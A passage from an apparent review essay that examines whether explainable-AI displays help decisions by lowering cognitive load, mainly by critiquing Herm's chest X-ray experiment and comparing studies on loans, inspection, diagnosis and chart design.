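The formula comes from a graph with effort on the horizontal axis and performance on the vertical. E is zero on the diagonal where *zP* equals *zR*, meaning performance is as far above or below average as effort. For any other point, the size of E is the perpendicular distance to that diagonal, which is why the formula includes √2. E is positive above the line, where people perform better than their effort would suggest, and negative below it.

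Suppose that physicians are right on 80% of scans with an outline on the original X-ray and 60% with the outline on a separate screen. The overall average is 70%, with a standard deviation of 12.5 percentage points, so *zP* is 0.8 for the first display and −0.8 for the second. Their effort ratings average 4 and 6, around an overall average of 5 with a standard deviation of 2, so *zR* is −0.5 and 0.5. The efficiency scores are

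original X-ray: (0.8 − (−0.5)) / √2 = 0.92

separate screen: (−0.8 − 0.5) / √2 = −0.92

The original X-ray is clearly better here, since physicians are more accurate with it and report less effort. The score is harder to defend when the more accurate display also takes more effort. In this example, a 12.5-percentage-point change in accuracy counts the same as a 2-point change in effort. A new display that lowered accuracy by 12.5 percentage points and effort ratings by 3 points would raise E by 0.35 and count as an improvement, although more patients would get the wrong diagnosis. Because z-scores depend on the other conditions in a study, a score of 0.92 in one experiment can't be compared with 0.92 in another.

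Nor can the score test whether lower effort improves performance. A drop in reported effort raises E even if accuracy stays exactly the same.

Herm adapted the formula to include decision time, reversing the time scores so that faster decisions count as positive:

mental efficiency = (*z* performance × *z* time − *z* effort) / √2

Multiplying performance by time causes a serious error, because the product of two negative numbers is positive. The table gives the scores for four decisions that all took average effort (*z* effort is zero).

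| Decision | *z* performance | *z* time (reversed) | Product | Mental efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and right | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Slow and wrong | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Slow and right | 1 | −1 | −1 | −0.71 |
| Fast and wrong | −1 | 1 | −1 | −0.71 |

Because the formula multiplies the time score by the performance score, a physician who is slow and wrong gets the same score as one who is quick and right, and a better score than one who is slow and right. If a decision takes exactly average time, the product is zero and accuracy has no effect on the score. In Herm's experiment, people were slowest and least accurate without an explanation, so multiplying their two below-average results raises that condition's score. Adding the time and performance scores, and dividing by √3 instead of √2, would avoid the error, but someone would still have to decide how many wrong diagnoses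 to accept in exchange for faster ones.

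## Did the most direct test show that lower load causes better and faster decisions?

Herm had found no evidence that lower load makes people more accurate or faster, so ran an experiment to test both assumptions. Medical students judged chest X-rays with and without explanations. They were more often right, and usually faster, with the explanations they rated as less effortful, and Herm concluded that both assumptions were correct. But differences between the explanations could have produced the effort ratings, the accuracy and the speed, even if effort itself did not affect the students' decisions.

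### The experiment

Herm trained an 11-layer neural network on public chest X-rays of healthy people and people with Covid-19. It correctly classified 96.43% of the images in a validation set. Herm then recruited 271 medical students through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Herm left out experienced physicians because they might already have biases about such AI systems. After excluding students for random answers, failed control questions or unusual completion times, Herm had 246 left. Of these, 84 had less than two years' experience in medicine and 61 had more than six.

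Each student completed six tasks, one without an explanation (the baseline) and one with each of five explanation formats. In a typical task, they saw an X-ray, an explanation image and a written description of how to read it. They answered yes or no to whether the patient had Covid-19, then rated their mental effort from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high), while the software timed them. Every task had an infected version and a healthy version, and each student saw one of the two at random.

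Herm took several precautions. Randomization kept practice from favoring any one format. The explanations used no colors and did not imitate well-known software. Students did not learn how accurate the network was, and a physician checked that the tasks were equally difficult.

| Explanation | Median effort (1 to 7) | Correct answers out of 246 | Accuracy | Average time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
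| None (baseline) | 6 | 120 | 49% | 72.6 |
| Model overview ("How") | 5 | 134 | 55% | 51.7 |
| Counterfactual ("How-To") | 5 | 160 | 65% | 49.8 |
| Similar examples ("What-Else") | 4 | 167 | 68% | 60.1 |
| Contrastive ("Why-Not") | 3 | 199 | 81% | 38.9 |
| Highlighted region ("Why") | 2 | 214 | 87% | 34.5 |

Students gave 94 more correct answers with a highlighted region than with no explanation, and took less than half as long. Chance would typically move an accuracy rate by only about three percentage points in a sample of this size. The gap also can't come from stronger students having had the better explanations, because every student used all of them.

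The X-rays are harder to rule out as a cause. Each format had one infected and one healthy image, so each accuracy rate rests on two X-rays. The formats probably had different pairs, because students would otherwise have seen the same images repeatedly. If the baseline pair was unusually hard to read, that alone would have raised effort, lowered accuracy and slowed people down. The physician's check makes this less likely, but Herm does not report how students did on the other images without help. Rotating the images so that each one appeared with every format would have ruled this out.

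Even so, a gap of 38 percentage points is large, and some of these explanations most likely helped these students a great deal. In the earlier notation, that help is the total effect of the explanation. The two assumptions concern only the part of that effect that passes through cognitive load.

### Did the explanations lower effort?

Every format had a lower median effort rating than the baseline, and Herm found each difference statistically significant. The tests treated the ratings as coming from separate groups, although the same students gave all of them. With differences this large, a test that accounted for this would hardly change the result.

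Herm also concluded that every format differs from every other in the effort it takes. The evidence is a Friedman test, which compares all the formats at once and can show only that they are not all the same. Model overviews and counterfactuals had the same median, 5. On the sample screen that Herm reproduces, the third and fifth points of the scale are both labeled "somewhat low," but in the results the fifth is "somewhat high." This may be a mistake in the illustration. If the students saw it too, ratings near the middle of the scale are unreliable, including those two medians of 5.

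The results of other experiments agree only in part. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) used tasks in Bayesian optimization, a method of finding good settings in few trials. Adding explanations significantly reduced people's ratings of mental demand and effort on the NASA-TLX, as in Herm's study. But among 213 participants, the three explanation formats did not differ significantly in overall task load (p = 0.89).

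*Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) compared several levels of explanation in breast cancer care, from none to increasingly detailed. One condition increased cognitive load, apparently because it introduced a different kind of information that took more effort to interpret. The paper also cites an earlier study in which people who received explanations reported about the same load as people who received only the AI's output.

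Explanations may have done so well in Herm's study because of the baseline. Students who cannot read an X-ray have to search it for something they may not recognize, and almost any hint will make that feel easier. Specialists may gain less because of the expertise reversal effect, and Herm cautions that the results may also change as people learn to use such systems. With more practice, students might no longer be overwhelmed by similar examples or a model overview, which contain more information, and might come to prefer them.

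### What the correlation of −0.86 measures

Herm plotted the percentage of correct answers at each of the seven effort levels to test whether less effort went with better performance. Spearman's rank correlation between effort and accuracy was −0.86 (p = 0.024). This measure is based only on rank order, so −1 would mean that accuracy fell with every step up in effort.

The 246 students gave 1,476 answers, but the p-value shows that the test used only seven data points. Seven accuracy rates can be ordered in 5,040 ways, and 120 of those orders (2.4%) give a correlation of 0.86 or stronger in either direction. That is exactly the p-value Herm reports. The same correlation across 1,476 separate answers would have a p-value close to zero.

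Correlations between group averages are usually much stronger than correlations between individual answers, because averaging removes most of the variation between answers. If accuracy fell steadily from 85% at effort level 1 to 55% at level 7, with 200 answers at each level, the seven averages would lie on a straight line and their correlation with effort would be −1. Across the 1,400 individual answers, the correlation between effort and being correct would be only −0.22, because some answers at the lowest level would be wrong and most at the highest level would be right. Effort would account for about 5% of the variation in whether an answer is right.

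The −0.86 therefore shows that accuracy tended to fall as reported effort rose, but not how steeply it fell or how well a student's effort rating predicted their answer. It gives every effort level equal weight, although the smallest had 46 answers and the largest 346. Each student's answers could also fall at several levels, so the seven accuracy rates are not independent, although the p-value assumes they are.

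Answers with an "extremely low" effort rating did not fit the pattern, because they were not the most accurate. Herm suggests that this level had too few answers to be reliable, or that people become careless when a task demands too little of them. If carelessness is the reason, lowering effort improves decisions only up to a point.

### What the correlation of 0.45 measures

Herm reports a correlation of 0.45 between effort and time (p = 2.78 × 10⁻¹²) but does not specify what counted as one data point. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Facilities* (Herm, 2023), the doctoral thesis that reprints the experiment, does not specify it either. The p-value narrows the possibilities because, for a given correlation, it depends on the number of data points.

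| If the data points were | Number | Approximate p-value for a correlation of 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| Averages for each effort level | 7 | 0.3 |
| One value for each student | 246 | 10⁻¹³ |
| All answers | 1,476 | 10⁻⁷⁴ |

None of these matches the reported p-value, which by the usual approximation fits between about 213 and 224 data points. Herm may have used one value per student and left some students out, but that is a guess. The Friedman test has a similar problem. If it had used all 246 students' ratings, its reported effect size of 0.64 would give a far smaller p-value than the one printed.

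The meaning of the correlation depends on what each data point represents. If each one is a student's average over all six tasks, the correlation means that students who generally report more effort also generally take longer. That could be true even if every explanation required the same effort, because some people are slow and conscientious. If each data point is a separate decision, the correlation mixes differences between students with differences between explanations and between X-rays. To test the assumption about speed, a researcher would need to check whether the same student decides faster on comparable X-rays when the load is lower.

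The averages for each format also show that lower load did not always come with faster decisions. Students rated similar examples as less effortful than counterfactuals or model overviews, but took about 10 seconds longer with them than with counterfactuals. Herm finds this surprising and attributes it to students' inexperience with such explanations. A simpler reason is that this format shows several images, which take time to look at even when each is easy to understand.

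### Where the extra accuracy came from

Without an explanation, students were right 120 times out of 246, about the 123 expected from guessing. Either they could not tell infected from healthy lungs in these X-rays, or most gave the same answer whichever version they saw, which would also make about half the answers right.

This is a problem for the idea that lower load produced the improvement. The baseline had the least on the screen, with no explanation to read or reconcile with the X-ray, so too much information cannot have held students back. They lacked knowledge of what to look for. A highlighted region can supply that knowledge by showing them which part of the lung to examine, but just making the task easier to process does not.

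The highlighted region must have helped students distinguish sick patients from healthy ones. If they had taken any outlined area as a sign of disease, they would have been right about the infected patients and wrong about the healthy ones, for an accuracy of about 50%. Their overall accuracy was 87%. Since infected and healthy cases were equally common, students must have been right at least 74% of the time on each.

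The students might also have copied the network's answer, if they could see it. Herm says they received the X-ray, the explanation image and the description, but doesn't mention the network's classification. The sample description says only that the outlined area was relevant to classifying the image as "Covid-19 or no Covid-19." However, the study followed the design of an earlier brain-scan experiment, also reprinted in Herm's thesis, in which the result, such as "Tumor," appeared with each explanation. The counterfactual format showed one scan that the network classified as a tumor and an altered one that it classified as healthy, which reveals the network's answer.

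With a model overview, students were right only 55% of the time. They could have done far better by copying the network, which is right 96% of the time, so either this format did not reveal the network's answer or many students ignored it. The highlighted region may have revealed the answer, since students would be right about 87% of the time, as they were, if most of them copied a correct answer. But they could also have reached that rate because the outline made the infection easy to see. Herm's results do not distinguish these two explanations, and only the second would mean that students had become better at reading the X-ray.

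Herm also does not report whether the network misclassified any of the images that students saw. The five formats used ten images in total. If Herm had drawn these at random, there would be about a 70% chance that the network was right on all ten. In that case, agreeing with the network was the same as being correct, so the experiment could not have detected overreliance. A student who accepted the network's answer at a glance would have been as accurate as one who checked the lung carefully, and would have reported less effort and finished sooner.

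Herm reports tendencies that could indicate overreliance, especially with the simplest explanations, and warns that these explanations probably lead people into error when the AI is wrong. The paper recommends combining them with features that make people think before accepting advice, and calls for research on whether people can detect the system's mistakes. But the experiment measured neither trust nor reliance, so it cannot test the assumption that lower load raises trust, and its evidence of overreliance is indirect.

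### How one cause can produce all three results

The format of an explanation can affect effort, accuracy and time separately. The three will then be correlated even if none of them affects the others, because they have a common cause. For example, in the invented data below, thirty students get an outline that makes the answer fairly clear, and thirty get no explanation. Within each group, effort varies between students but doesn't affect how often they are right or how long they take.

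| Explanation | Effort rating | Students | Correct | Average time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outline | 2 | 10 | 9 | 35 |
| Outline | 3 | 10 | 9 | 35 |
| Outline | 4 | 10 | 9 | 35 |
| None | 4 | 10 | 5 | 70 |
| None | 5 | 10 | 5 | 70 |
| None | 6 | 10 | 5 | 70 |

Grouping these answers by effort, as Herm did, gives accuracy rates of 90%, 90%, 70%, 50% and 50% for effort ratings from 2 to 6. Across the five groups, the correlation between effort and accuracy is −0.95. Average time rises from 35 to 70 seconds, so less effort also seems to mean faster decisions. Across individual answers, the correlation between effort and accuracy is weaker, at −0.34, but still appears to support the assumption.

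Within each group, effort and accuracy are uncorrelated. Students with the outline are right nine times out of ten whether they rate their effort 2 or 4. Making the outline easier to read, so that everyone rated their effort 2, would not produce more correct answers. The outline helps because of what it shows, and the change in effort is a side effect. In the earlier notation, *b* is zero and the whole improvement comes from *c*.

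Herm's real data may not be like this. Lower effort may have contributed to the improvement, and the averages for each format would look much the same either way. Comparing students who used the same format on the same X-ray but reported different amounts of effort could help test this with the existing answers. If those who reported less effort were no more accurate, the case for the assumption would be much weaker.

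Even if students who reported less effort were more accurate, something else could be the cause. A student who has seen many chest X-rays will find the task easier and be right more often, and effort ratings partly reflect how confident people are. Herm randomized which version of an image students saw but could not randomize the effort they reported. A mediation analysis that includes the ratings does not remove this problem, because it is valid only if nothing unmeasured affects both effort and accuracy.

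### What would show that load matters

Asking people to remember digits while they read the X-ray changes load without changing the information. To test whether the outline helps by reducing load, an experimenter could randomly assign students to four conditions: with or without an outline, and with or without digits to remember. Each X-ray would appear in all four conditions.

Suppose that students with the outline are right 80% of the time and students without it 60%. Suppose also that remembering digits raises load by 2 points on a rating scale and lowers accuracy by 10 percentage points, with or without the outline. Each point of load then lowers accuracy by 5 percentage points. If the outline lowers load by 1 point, the lower load accounts for 5 of the 20 percentage points that the outline adds, and the other 15 come from what the outline shows.

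The calculation assumes that a point of load has the same effect whether it comes from digits or from a confusing display. An experimenter could check this by also varying where the outline appears. If both changes lower accuracy by a similar amount per point of load, load is a much more plausible cause than something specific to remembering digits.

Students may also respond to higher load by trying harder or by giving up. Buçinca and colleagues point out that people avoid mental effort unless something motivates or forces them, and that they decide quite differently depending on whether they make the effort. An experiment that raises load may therefore change how carefully people think as well as how much working memory they have left. Telling some students to check every answer would show how much the results depend on the effort students choose to make.

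The AI would also have to make mistakes often enough for researchers to measure how people respond to them. For example, an easy display might lead people to accept 95% of the AI's answers, right or wrong, while a more demanding display makes them check, so that they accept 85% of correct answers and reject 60% of wrong ones. If the AI is always right, people are right 95% of the time with the easy display and 85% with the demanding one, so lower effort appears to improve decisions. If the AI is right only 75% of the time, as in the food experiments by Buçinca and colleagues, people are right about 73% of the time with the easy display and 79% with the demanding one. The demanding display produces better decisions whenever the AI's accuracy is below about 85%.

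## Do explanations that take less effort lead to more correct decisions?

Explanations that take less effort do not reliably lead to more correct decisions. In some experiments, effort fell while accuracy rose. In others, accuracy rose with no change in effort, or people rated a decision as easy but got it wrong. None of these experiments changed cognitive load separately from the explanation, so they can't directly measure the effect of load on accuracy. But if an explanation improves accuracy mainly by lowering load, load should fall when accuracy rises, and researchers who measured both can check whether it did.

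### Higher accuracy for the same effort

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) tested explanations on people doing familiar work. Forty-eight workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland inspected 200 images of circuit boards for defects, and 113 radiologists in the United States inspected 50 chest X-rays for lung lesions. An AI scored each image from 0 to 100, with scores below 90 suggesting a defect or lesion. Some participants, chosen at random, saw only the score, while the others also saw a heatmap marking the suspect parts of the image.

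In the study, 14% of the images contained a defect or a lesion, so someone who approved every image would have been right 86% of the time. Senoner and colleagues therefore used balanced accuracy, which averages the percentage correct on images with a problem and the percentage correct on images without one. Approving every image would give a balanced accuracy of 50%. They also repeated the factory task with members of the public; 151 saw the score alone and 137 saw the heatmap too. Participants rated the task's mental demand and their own effort once, at the end, from 1 to 7.

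| Participants | Gain in balanced accuracy with heatmaps (percentage points) | Mental demand, without and with heatmaps | Effort, without and with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory workers | 7.7 | 3.41, 3.54 | 4.00, 4.00 |
| Radiologists | 4.7 | 3.80, 3.73 | 3.33, 3.36 |
| Members of the public | 6.3 | 4.72, 4.87 | 5.18, 5.29 |

Accuracy rose in all three groups, while the ratings barely moved. Senoner and colleagues don't test the differences in ratings, but they report averages and standard deviations, which allow a rough calculation. For members of the public, the 95% confidence interval for the change in mental demand runs from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.5. In Herm's experiment, highlighted regions raised accuracy by 9.5 percentage points for each one-point fall in the median effort rating. Even if lower effort caused that entire gain, and a one-point fall had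 the same effect here, the largest fall in the interval, 0.2 points, would explain only about 2 of the 6.3 percentage points by which accuracy rose.

The heatmaps may still have made each image less demanding. Workers could have used the attention they saved to inspect the boards more carefully, and so reported the same effort as workers without heatmaps. The effort ratings can't rule this out, but the heatmaps also showed workers where to look, which the score did not. A worker can check the marked spot, then accept the AI's advice if a component is missing or reject it if there is only dust. Factory workers with heatmaps overruled 96.9% of the AI's wrong predictions, compared with 86.4% for those without.

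Heatmaps improved radiologists' accuracy only on healthy X-rays. The radiologists detected 90.4% of the X-rays with lesions with or without heatmaps, but wrongly flagged fewer healthy ones when they had them (about 23% against about 32%, calculated from the balanced accuracy). With heatmaps, they followed more of the AI's correct predictions (82.1% against 72.4%) but overruled fewer of its wrong ones (50.8% against 57.7%). At about the same reported effort, heatmaps helped factory workers catch the AI's errors but may have led radiologists to accept more of them.

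### Less effort and more success

Effort fell and accuracy rose in the Bayesian optimization experiment, *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do*. Its 213 participants tried to soft-boil eggs in a simulated cooker by adjusting settings such as the egg's mass, its starting temperature and the altitude. An AI recommended values, some of them deliberately wrong. Participants had five attempts per egg and were told after each one whether the egg was undercooked, overcooked or perfect. They cooked three eggs with only the recommendations, then three more with an explanation as well, which was a bar chart, a set of rules or a short text.

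Without explanations, 185 of the 639 eggs (29%) came out perfect, compared with 344 of 639 (54%) with explanations. On scales from 0 to 100, ratings of mental demand fell from 64.8 to 58.6 and ratings of effort from 64.3 to 57.7. These results fit the assumption about performance, but other features of the experiment could have produced them.

Participants always cooked the eggs with explanations second, after a training egg and three others, and practice alone can make a task easier and improve the results. They also knew how many eggs they had cooked perfectly when they rated their workload. The experiments with false feedback showed that people report less effort when they think they have done well, so part of the drop in reported effort may result from the extra success.

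The explanations also came close to giving the answer. For the ostrich egg, participants could set the yolk temperature anywhere from 60 to 90 degrees. The text explanation gave a recommended range of 61 to 62, and the correct value was 62. Narrowing a 30-degree range to one degree makes the task less demanding, but it would help even somebody with unlimited working memory. Much of the improvement is therefore probably *c*, the effect that does not come from lower load.

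The overall NASA-TLX score did not change significantly, although mental demand, effort and frustration all fell. The performance scale may be the reason. A high score on that scale normally means poor performance, but here it meant good performance, and the average rose by 17 points. If the researchers added it to the total without reversing it, the improvement counted as extra load and canceled out most of the fall on the other scales. The four scales with published averages would then lower the six-scale total by only about 0.6 points, compared with about 6 if the performance scale were reversed.

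### Easy decisions on wrong advice

Neither experiment shows what happens when wrong advice looks convincing. In *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users’ decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025), 288 people decided whether to approve loans, using details such as the applicant's income and credit history. One group worked without AI. The other five saw an AI's recommendation, its confidence in that recommendation and its accuracy in earlier testing (83%). Four of these groups also received an explanation: similar examples, feature weights, if-then rules or counterfactuals.

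Participants practiced on eight loans with feedback, then decided on eight more without it. Cau and Spano chose the loans so that the AI was right on five of the final eight. The experiment measured cognitive load by asking participants after each decision to rate its difficulty from 1 (very easy) to 7 (very difficult). The table lists the eight loans from easiest to hardest. The percentages appear to be based on the 240 people who saw the AI's advice.

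| AI's recommendation | AI's confidence | Average difficulty | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | High | 3.1 | 90.4% |
| Right | High | 3.3 | 85.4% |
| Wrong | High | 3.3 | 14.6% |
| Wrong | High | 3.4 | 27.1% |
| Wrong | Low | 3.5 | 27.9% |
| Right | Low | 3.7 | 56.2% |
| Right | Low | 3.8 | 71.2% |
| Right | Low | 3.8 | 44.2% |

Two of the loans have the same difficulty rating, 3.3. The AI was confident on both, and 85.4% of people followed it each time. Because the AI was right about only one of them, 85.4% of decisions were correct on that loan and only 14.6% on the other.

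The relationship between cognitive load and accuracy depends on which loans are counted. Across the five loans with correct advice, the correlation between difficulty and accuracy is −0.85, close to the −0.86 that Herm reported. Across the three with wrong advice, the correlation reverses, and the loan that people found easiest had the fewest correct decisions. Across all eight, the correlation is only −0.15. Eight loans are far too few for a general estimate, but an experimenter who had used only correct advice would have found strong support for the assumption that less effort leads to more correct decisions.

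High AI confidence lowered difficulty ratings by 0.41 points on average, so people seem to have found these decisions easier. It also made them more likely to follow the recommendation. Following confident recommendations is useful if the AI's confidence tracks its accuracy, but two of the four high-confidence recommendations in this experiment were wrong.

The results for explanation formats are less clear. Cau and Spano predicted that feature weights would produce the most accurate decisions, but their planned analysis did not detect an effect of format on accuracy. They had set a strict significance threshold of 0.01 because they were testing several predictions, and neither feature weights (p = 0.035) nor counterfactuals (p = 0.015) met it. No two groups differed significantly in accuracy.

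Cau and Spano then ran unplanned analyses and concluded that counterfactuals improved accuracy overall. They also concluded that, when the AI was right, counterfactuals made people rely on it more and lowered their cognitive load, but tended to make their decisions less accurate. Counterfactuals can't have both increased reliance and reduced accuracy in those cases, because with only two possible decisions, following the AI's correct advice was the only way to be right.

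The numbers are consistent if they are interaction terms, which compare an explanation's effect on correct advice with its effect on wrong advice. On that reading, counterfactuals multiplied the odds of a correct decision by about 2.4 when the AI was wrong (0.87 in log-odds), so someone who catches 20% of the AI's errors would catch about 37% with counterfactuals. When the AI was right, they made almost no difference (0.87 − 0.84 = 0.03). The load result would also mean that counterfactuals lowered difficulty by about half a point more on correct advice than on wrong advice. Accuracy therefore improved on the loans where load fell less, or did not fall at all. That pattern is hard to explain if lower load is what improves decisions, although results from unplanned analyses like this one often fail to replicate.

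Two other details suggest that the explanations' content mattered more than their ease. The similar examples and the counterfactuals had almost the same layout, a table of three other applications with the differences highlighted, but the examples had no measurable effect on accuracy, reliance or load. In ratings at the end, participants also found counterfactuals harder to understand than feature weights. The difficulty question was about the decision, so participants could find an explanation hard to understand without finding the decision harder.

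### Experiments too small to detect a difference

The format of an explanation can change the load people report while accuracy appears to stay the same. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 22 general practitioners to diagnose lung conditions that are easy to confuse, such as early cancer and tuberculosis, with help from a medical chatbot. The doctors read each patient's file for up to 90 seconds, saw the chatbot's diagnosis and an explanation of it, and then chose one of three diagnoses. Each doctor diagnosed 40 patients, using four explanation formats with both a more reliable and a less reliable version of the chatbot, and rated their workload on the NASA-TLX after every five patients.

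| Format | Reported load | Accuracy | Approximate errors in 220 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 6.87 | 97.3% | 6 |
| Table | 7.34 | 96.8% | 7 |
| Highlighted text | 7.92 | 96.4% | 8 |
| Flowchart | 8.35 | 95.5% | 10 |

The differences in load were statistically significant, but the differences in accuracy were not. Accuracy did fall at every step as load rose, as the assumption about performance predicts. This pattern depends on four errors, so it could easily be due to chance, though it could also be real. A rough 95% confidence interval for the decision tree's advantage in accuracy over the flowchart runs from about −1 to +5 percentage points, if we treat a doctor's accuracy with one format as unrelated to their accuracy with the other. Doctors were wrong 4.5% of the time with the flowchart, so the data are compatible with the decision tree preventing anywhere from none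 to nearly all of those errors.

Chu and colleagues had calculated that 16 participants would be enough to detect a medium-sized effect, but they warn that their sample may have been too small to detect a small one. The doctors were also right so often that there was little room for improvement, so harder cases might have shown a difference between the formats.

The chatbot's reliability affected accuracy, which was 97.5% with the more reliable version and 95.5% with the less reliable one. Cognitive load was slightly higher with the more reliable version (7.95 against 7.28), but the difference was not significant. As in Senoner's experiments, decisions improved with no sign of lower load.

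The egg experiment's finding that format makes no difference has a similar weakness. Each format had 71 participants, and success rates varied widely between people, with a standard deviation of 32 percentage points. The margin of error for comparing two formats is therefore about 11 percentage points. For mental demand, it is about 9 points out of 100. The researchers found that adding an explanation reduced mental demand by 6 points, and the experiment would probably have missed a difference that large between two formats.

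"No significant difference" is evidence of no effect only when the confidence interval rules out every difference large enough to matter. The ratings from Senoner's 288 members of the public nearly meet this standard, because they rule out more than a tiny fall in mental demand. The accuracy results from 22 doctors do not rule out differences large enough to matter.

### What simpler explanations leave out

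Designers who want to lower load need to estimate it before they show anyone an explanation. Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues (2020), in *COGAM*, developed a way to do this for charts that explain predicted house prices. They started from a generalized additive model, which has a separate curve for each feature, such as the number of rooms, and adds up the values from the curves. These models can be accurate, but a user may have to study a dozen line graphs. A sparse linear model is simpler because it uses only a few features, each with a single weight, so it fits into one bar chart. COGAM combines the two. It keeps and smooths the most informative curves, turns others into bars and drops the rest.

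Abdul and colleagues compared these displays by counting visual chunks, the pieces into which a reader is likely to divide a chart. A new chunk starts wherever a curve changes direction, so a curve that rises, falls and rises again has three chunks. A straight line has one chunk, and so does a bar.

The researchers then timed 305 people as they each studied and memorized one of 27 displays. If the researchers used natural logarithms, their results imply that each chunk of a curve added about 4% to reading time, each straight-line graph about 7% and each bar about 5%. People therefore read a weight faster from a bar than from a line graph. The researchers also report that a bar counts for 0.686 times as much as a chunk of a curve, but their coefficients give about 1.2. The lower figure is roughly the ratio of a bar to a straight-line graph. Chunk counts, age and how well people remembered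 the display together accounted for only 34% of the variation in the logarithm of reading time.

The effect of simplifying on accuracy varied across the four datasets that Abdul and colleagues tried, which covered house prices in two places, the strength of concrete and the quality of wine. For some, a COGAM display predicted real outcomes about as well as the full set of curves and needed no more reading than the simplest chart. For others, each reduction in load made the predictions less accurate. For one of the housing datasets, the simplest chart was slightly more accurate than the full curves.

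Abdul and colleagues next compared the three kinds of display in a study of 398 people, and concluded that COGAM can lower load without lowering accuracy, or raise accuracy without raising load. They measured accuracy on tasks in which participants memorized a display, redrew its curves and worked out how a change in one feature would change the predicted price. Participants never had to decide whether to take advice that might be wrong, so the study did not test whether COGAM leads to more correct decisions. The researchers also picked a COGAM display that had done especially well in the simulations, and admitted only people who passed a chart-reading test, which excluded most of the 1,858 who tried.

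*Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots* (Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues, 2024) later examined how features such as the number of turning points (peaks and troughs) relate to the cognitive load people perceive, rather than to reading time.

*Incremental XAI* (Bo, Hao and Lim, 2024) gives an example of how a simple explanation can mislead. A single weight might add $17,000 to a house's predicted price for each bathroom. That suits smaller houses, but in larger ones, where the fittings may be more luxurious, each bathroom might add $68,000. The simple explanation is easier to read and remember, but a buyer who relied on it for a large house with three bathrooms would undervalue the bathrooms by $153,000, at $51,000 instead of $204,000. The paper proposes teaching the common rule first and adding the exception later, so that people don't have to learn everything at once.

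### Results pooled across many experiments

In a 2025 version of the meta-analysis mentioned earlier, Haag pooled experiments on classification tasks and found that people did better with explained AI advice than without it. But the explanations were not the main reason for the improvement, and the type of explanation made little difference. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments and found no significant difference in joint human-AI performance with and without explanations.

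People who get an explanation usually get the AI's recommendation as well, so if they decide better than people who get neither, the recommendation may be the reason. Senoner and colleagues avoided this problem by giving everyone the same AI score. They found gains of 5 to 8 percentage points, compared with 1.5 points in an earlier medical experiment they cite, in which some of the explanations were deliberately biased.

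An average near zero can also result from effects that cancel out. An explanation may help people check advice in one task and persuade them to accept errors in another. Most of the pooled experiments did not measure load, so the meta-analyses can't show whether the explanations that helped were the ones that took less effort. The meta-analyses do make it unlikely that explanations improve decisions regardless of task and design.

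### When a task demands too little

Lower load might also harm decisions by making people less attentive, as Herm suggested for the students who reported the least effort. Young and Stanton (2002) proposed in *Malleable Attentional Resources Theory* that people's capacity for attention shrinks when a task demands very little. They tested the idea in a driving simulator. As automation took over more of the driving, people had more time for a secondary task but got less of it done for each second they spent looking at it.

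*Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua, 2022) tested AI advice in an experiment with 181 professional recruiters, who each assessed 44 résumés. Recruiters with a higher-quality AI were less accurate than those with a lower-quality one, spent less time on each résumé, and were more likely to accept the AI's choice automatically.

The recruiters' results concern effort more than cognitive load. Résumés were just as demanding to read with either AI, but recruiters with the better AI had less reason to read them. Neither experiment varied explanations, so they don't show how easy an explanation has to be before people stop checking. In the loan experiment, people may have stopped checking when the AI was confident, or they may have checked but found nothing wrong because most of them knew little about loans.

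The table below lists the experiments that measured both load and some form of accuracy.

| Study | Participants and task | Measure of load | Change in load | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herm | 271 medical students, of whom 246 remained after exclusions, chest X-rays | One effort rating per decision | Lower with every format | Higher with every format |
| Senoner and colleagues | 48 factory workers, 113 radiologists and 288 members of the public, visual inspection | Ratings of mental demand and effort at the end | Almost none | Higher by 4.7 to 7.7 percentage points |
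| *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* | 213 people, simulated egg cooker | NASA-TLX after each half | Lower mental demand and effort, with no detected difference between formats | Success up from 29% to 54%, with no detected difference between formats |
| Cau and Spano | 288 people, loan approvals | One difficulty rating per decision | Lower when the AI was confident | No detected difference between formats, and very low when the AI was confidently wrong |
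| Chu and colleagues | 22 doctors, lung diagnoses | NASA-TLX after every five patients | Lowest with decision trees, highest with flowcharts | No detected difference between formats, in a small sample with few errors |
| Abdul and colleagues | 398 people, understanding predicted house prices | Reading time, effort ratings and memory | Lower with COGAM than with full curves | No loss of understanding, with decisions not tested |

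## Does lower load make decisions faster?

Lower reported load came with faster decisions in some experiments, but with unchanged or longer decision times in others. A fast decision can also mean that someone accepted the AI's advice without reading the explanation, so decision times are hard to interpret without knowing how people responded to wrong advice.

### Time as a measure and as an outcome

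Researchers who use time to measure load, as Abdul and colleagues did with their house-price charts, can't use the same measurement to test whether lower load saves time. In some computer models of human thinking, a task's workload is the time its mental processes need to run, so lower load saves time by definition.

Rating effort separately from time avoids this circularity, but effort and time need not rise together in a straight line. Leppink and Pérez-Fuster, whom Herm cites in support of a link between the two, reanalyzed four studies in which people had rated their effort repeatedly. A straight line best fitted effort and viewing time in one study, but a curve was better for effort and response time in another. Curves also fitted better in the other two studies, which compared effort with workload and with how certain people were of their answers.

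If the relationship between effort and time is curved, an extra point of effort may add many seconds at one end of the scale and few at the other, or even coincide with a shorter time. A hypothetical physician spends 30 seconds on a clear X-ray and rates the effort 2, then spends 60 seconds on an ambiguous one and rates it 4. The physician gives up on a confusing third X-ray after 30 seconds and rates it 6. The correlation between effort and time is zero, although the two are related. A single positive correlation, like Herm's 0.45, also doesn't show that reducing effort would save time at every level of effort.

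### Less load, but no time saved

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) measured cognitive load and time separately. Its 70 participants watched videos of an AI agent struggling to make coffee in a simple computer game because an object was missing, blocked or in the wrong place, and had to work out what had gone wrong. Everyone also saw four snapshots from the video. For 37 participants, each snapshot came with a generated picture of what the agent had predicted it would see.

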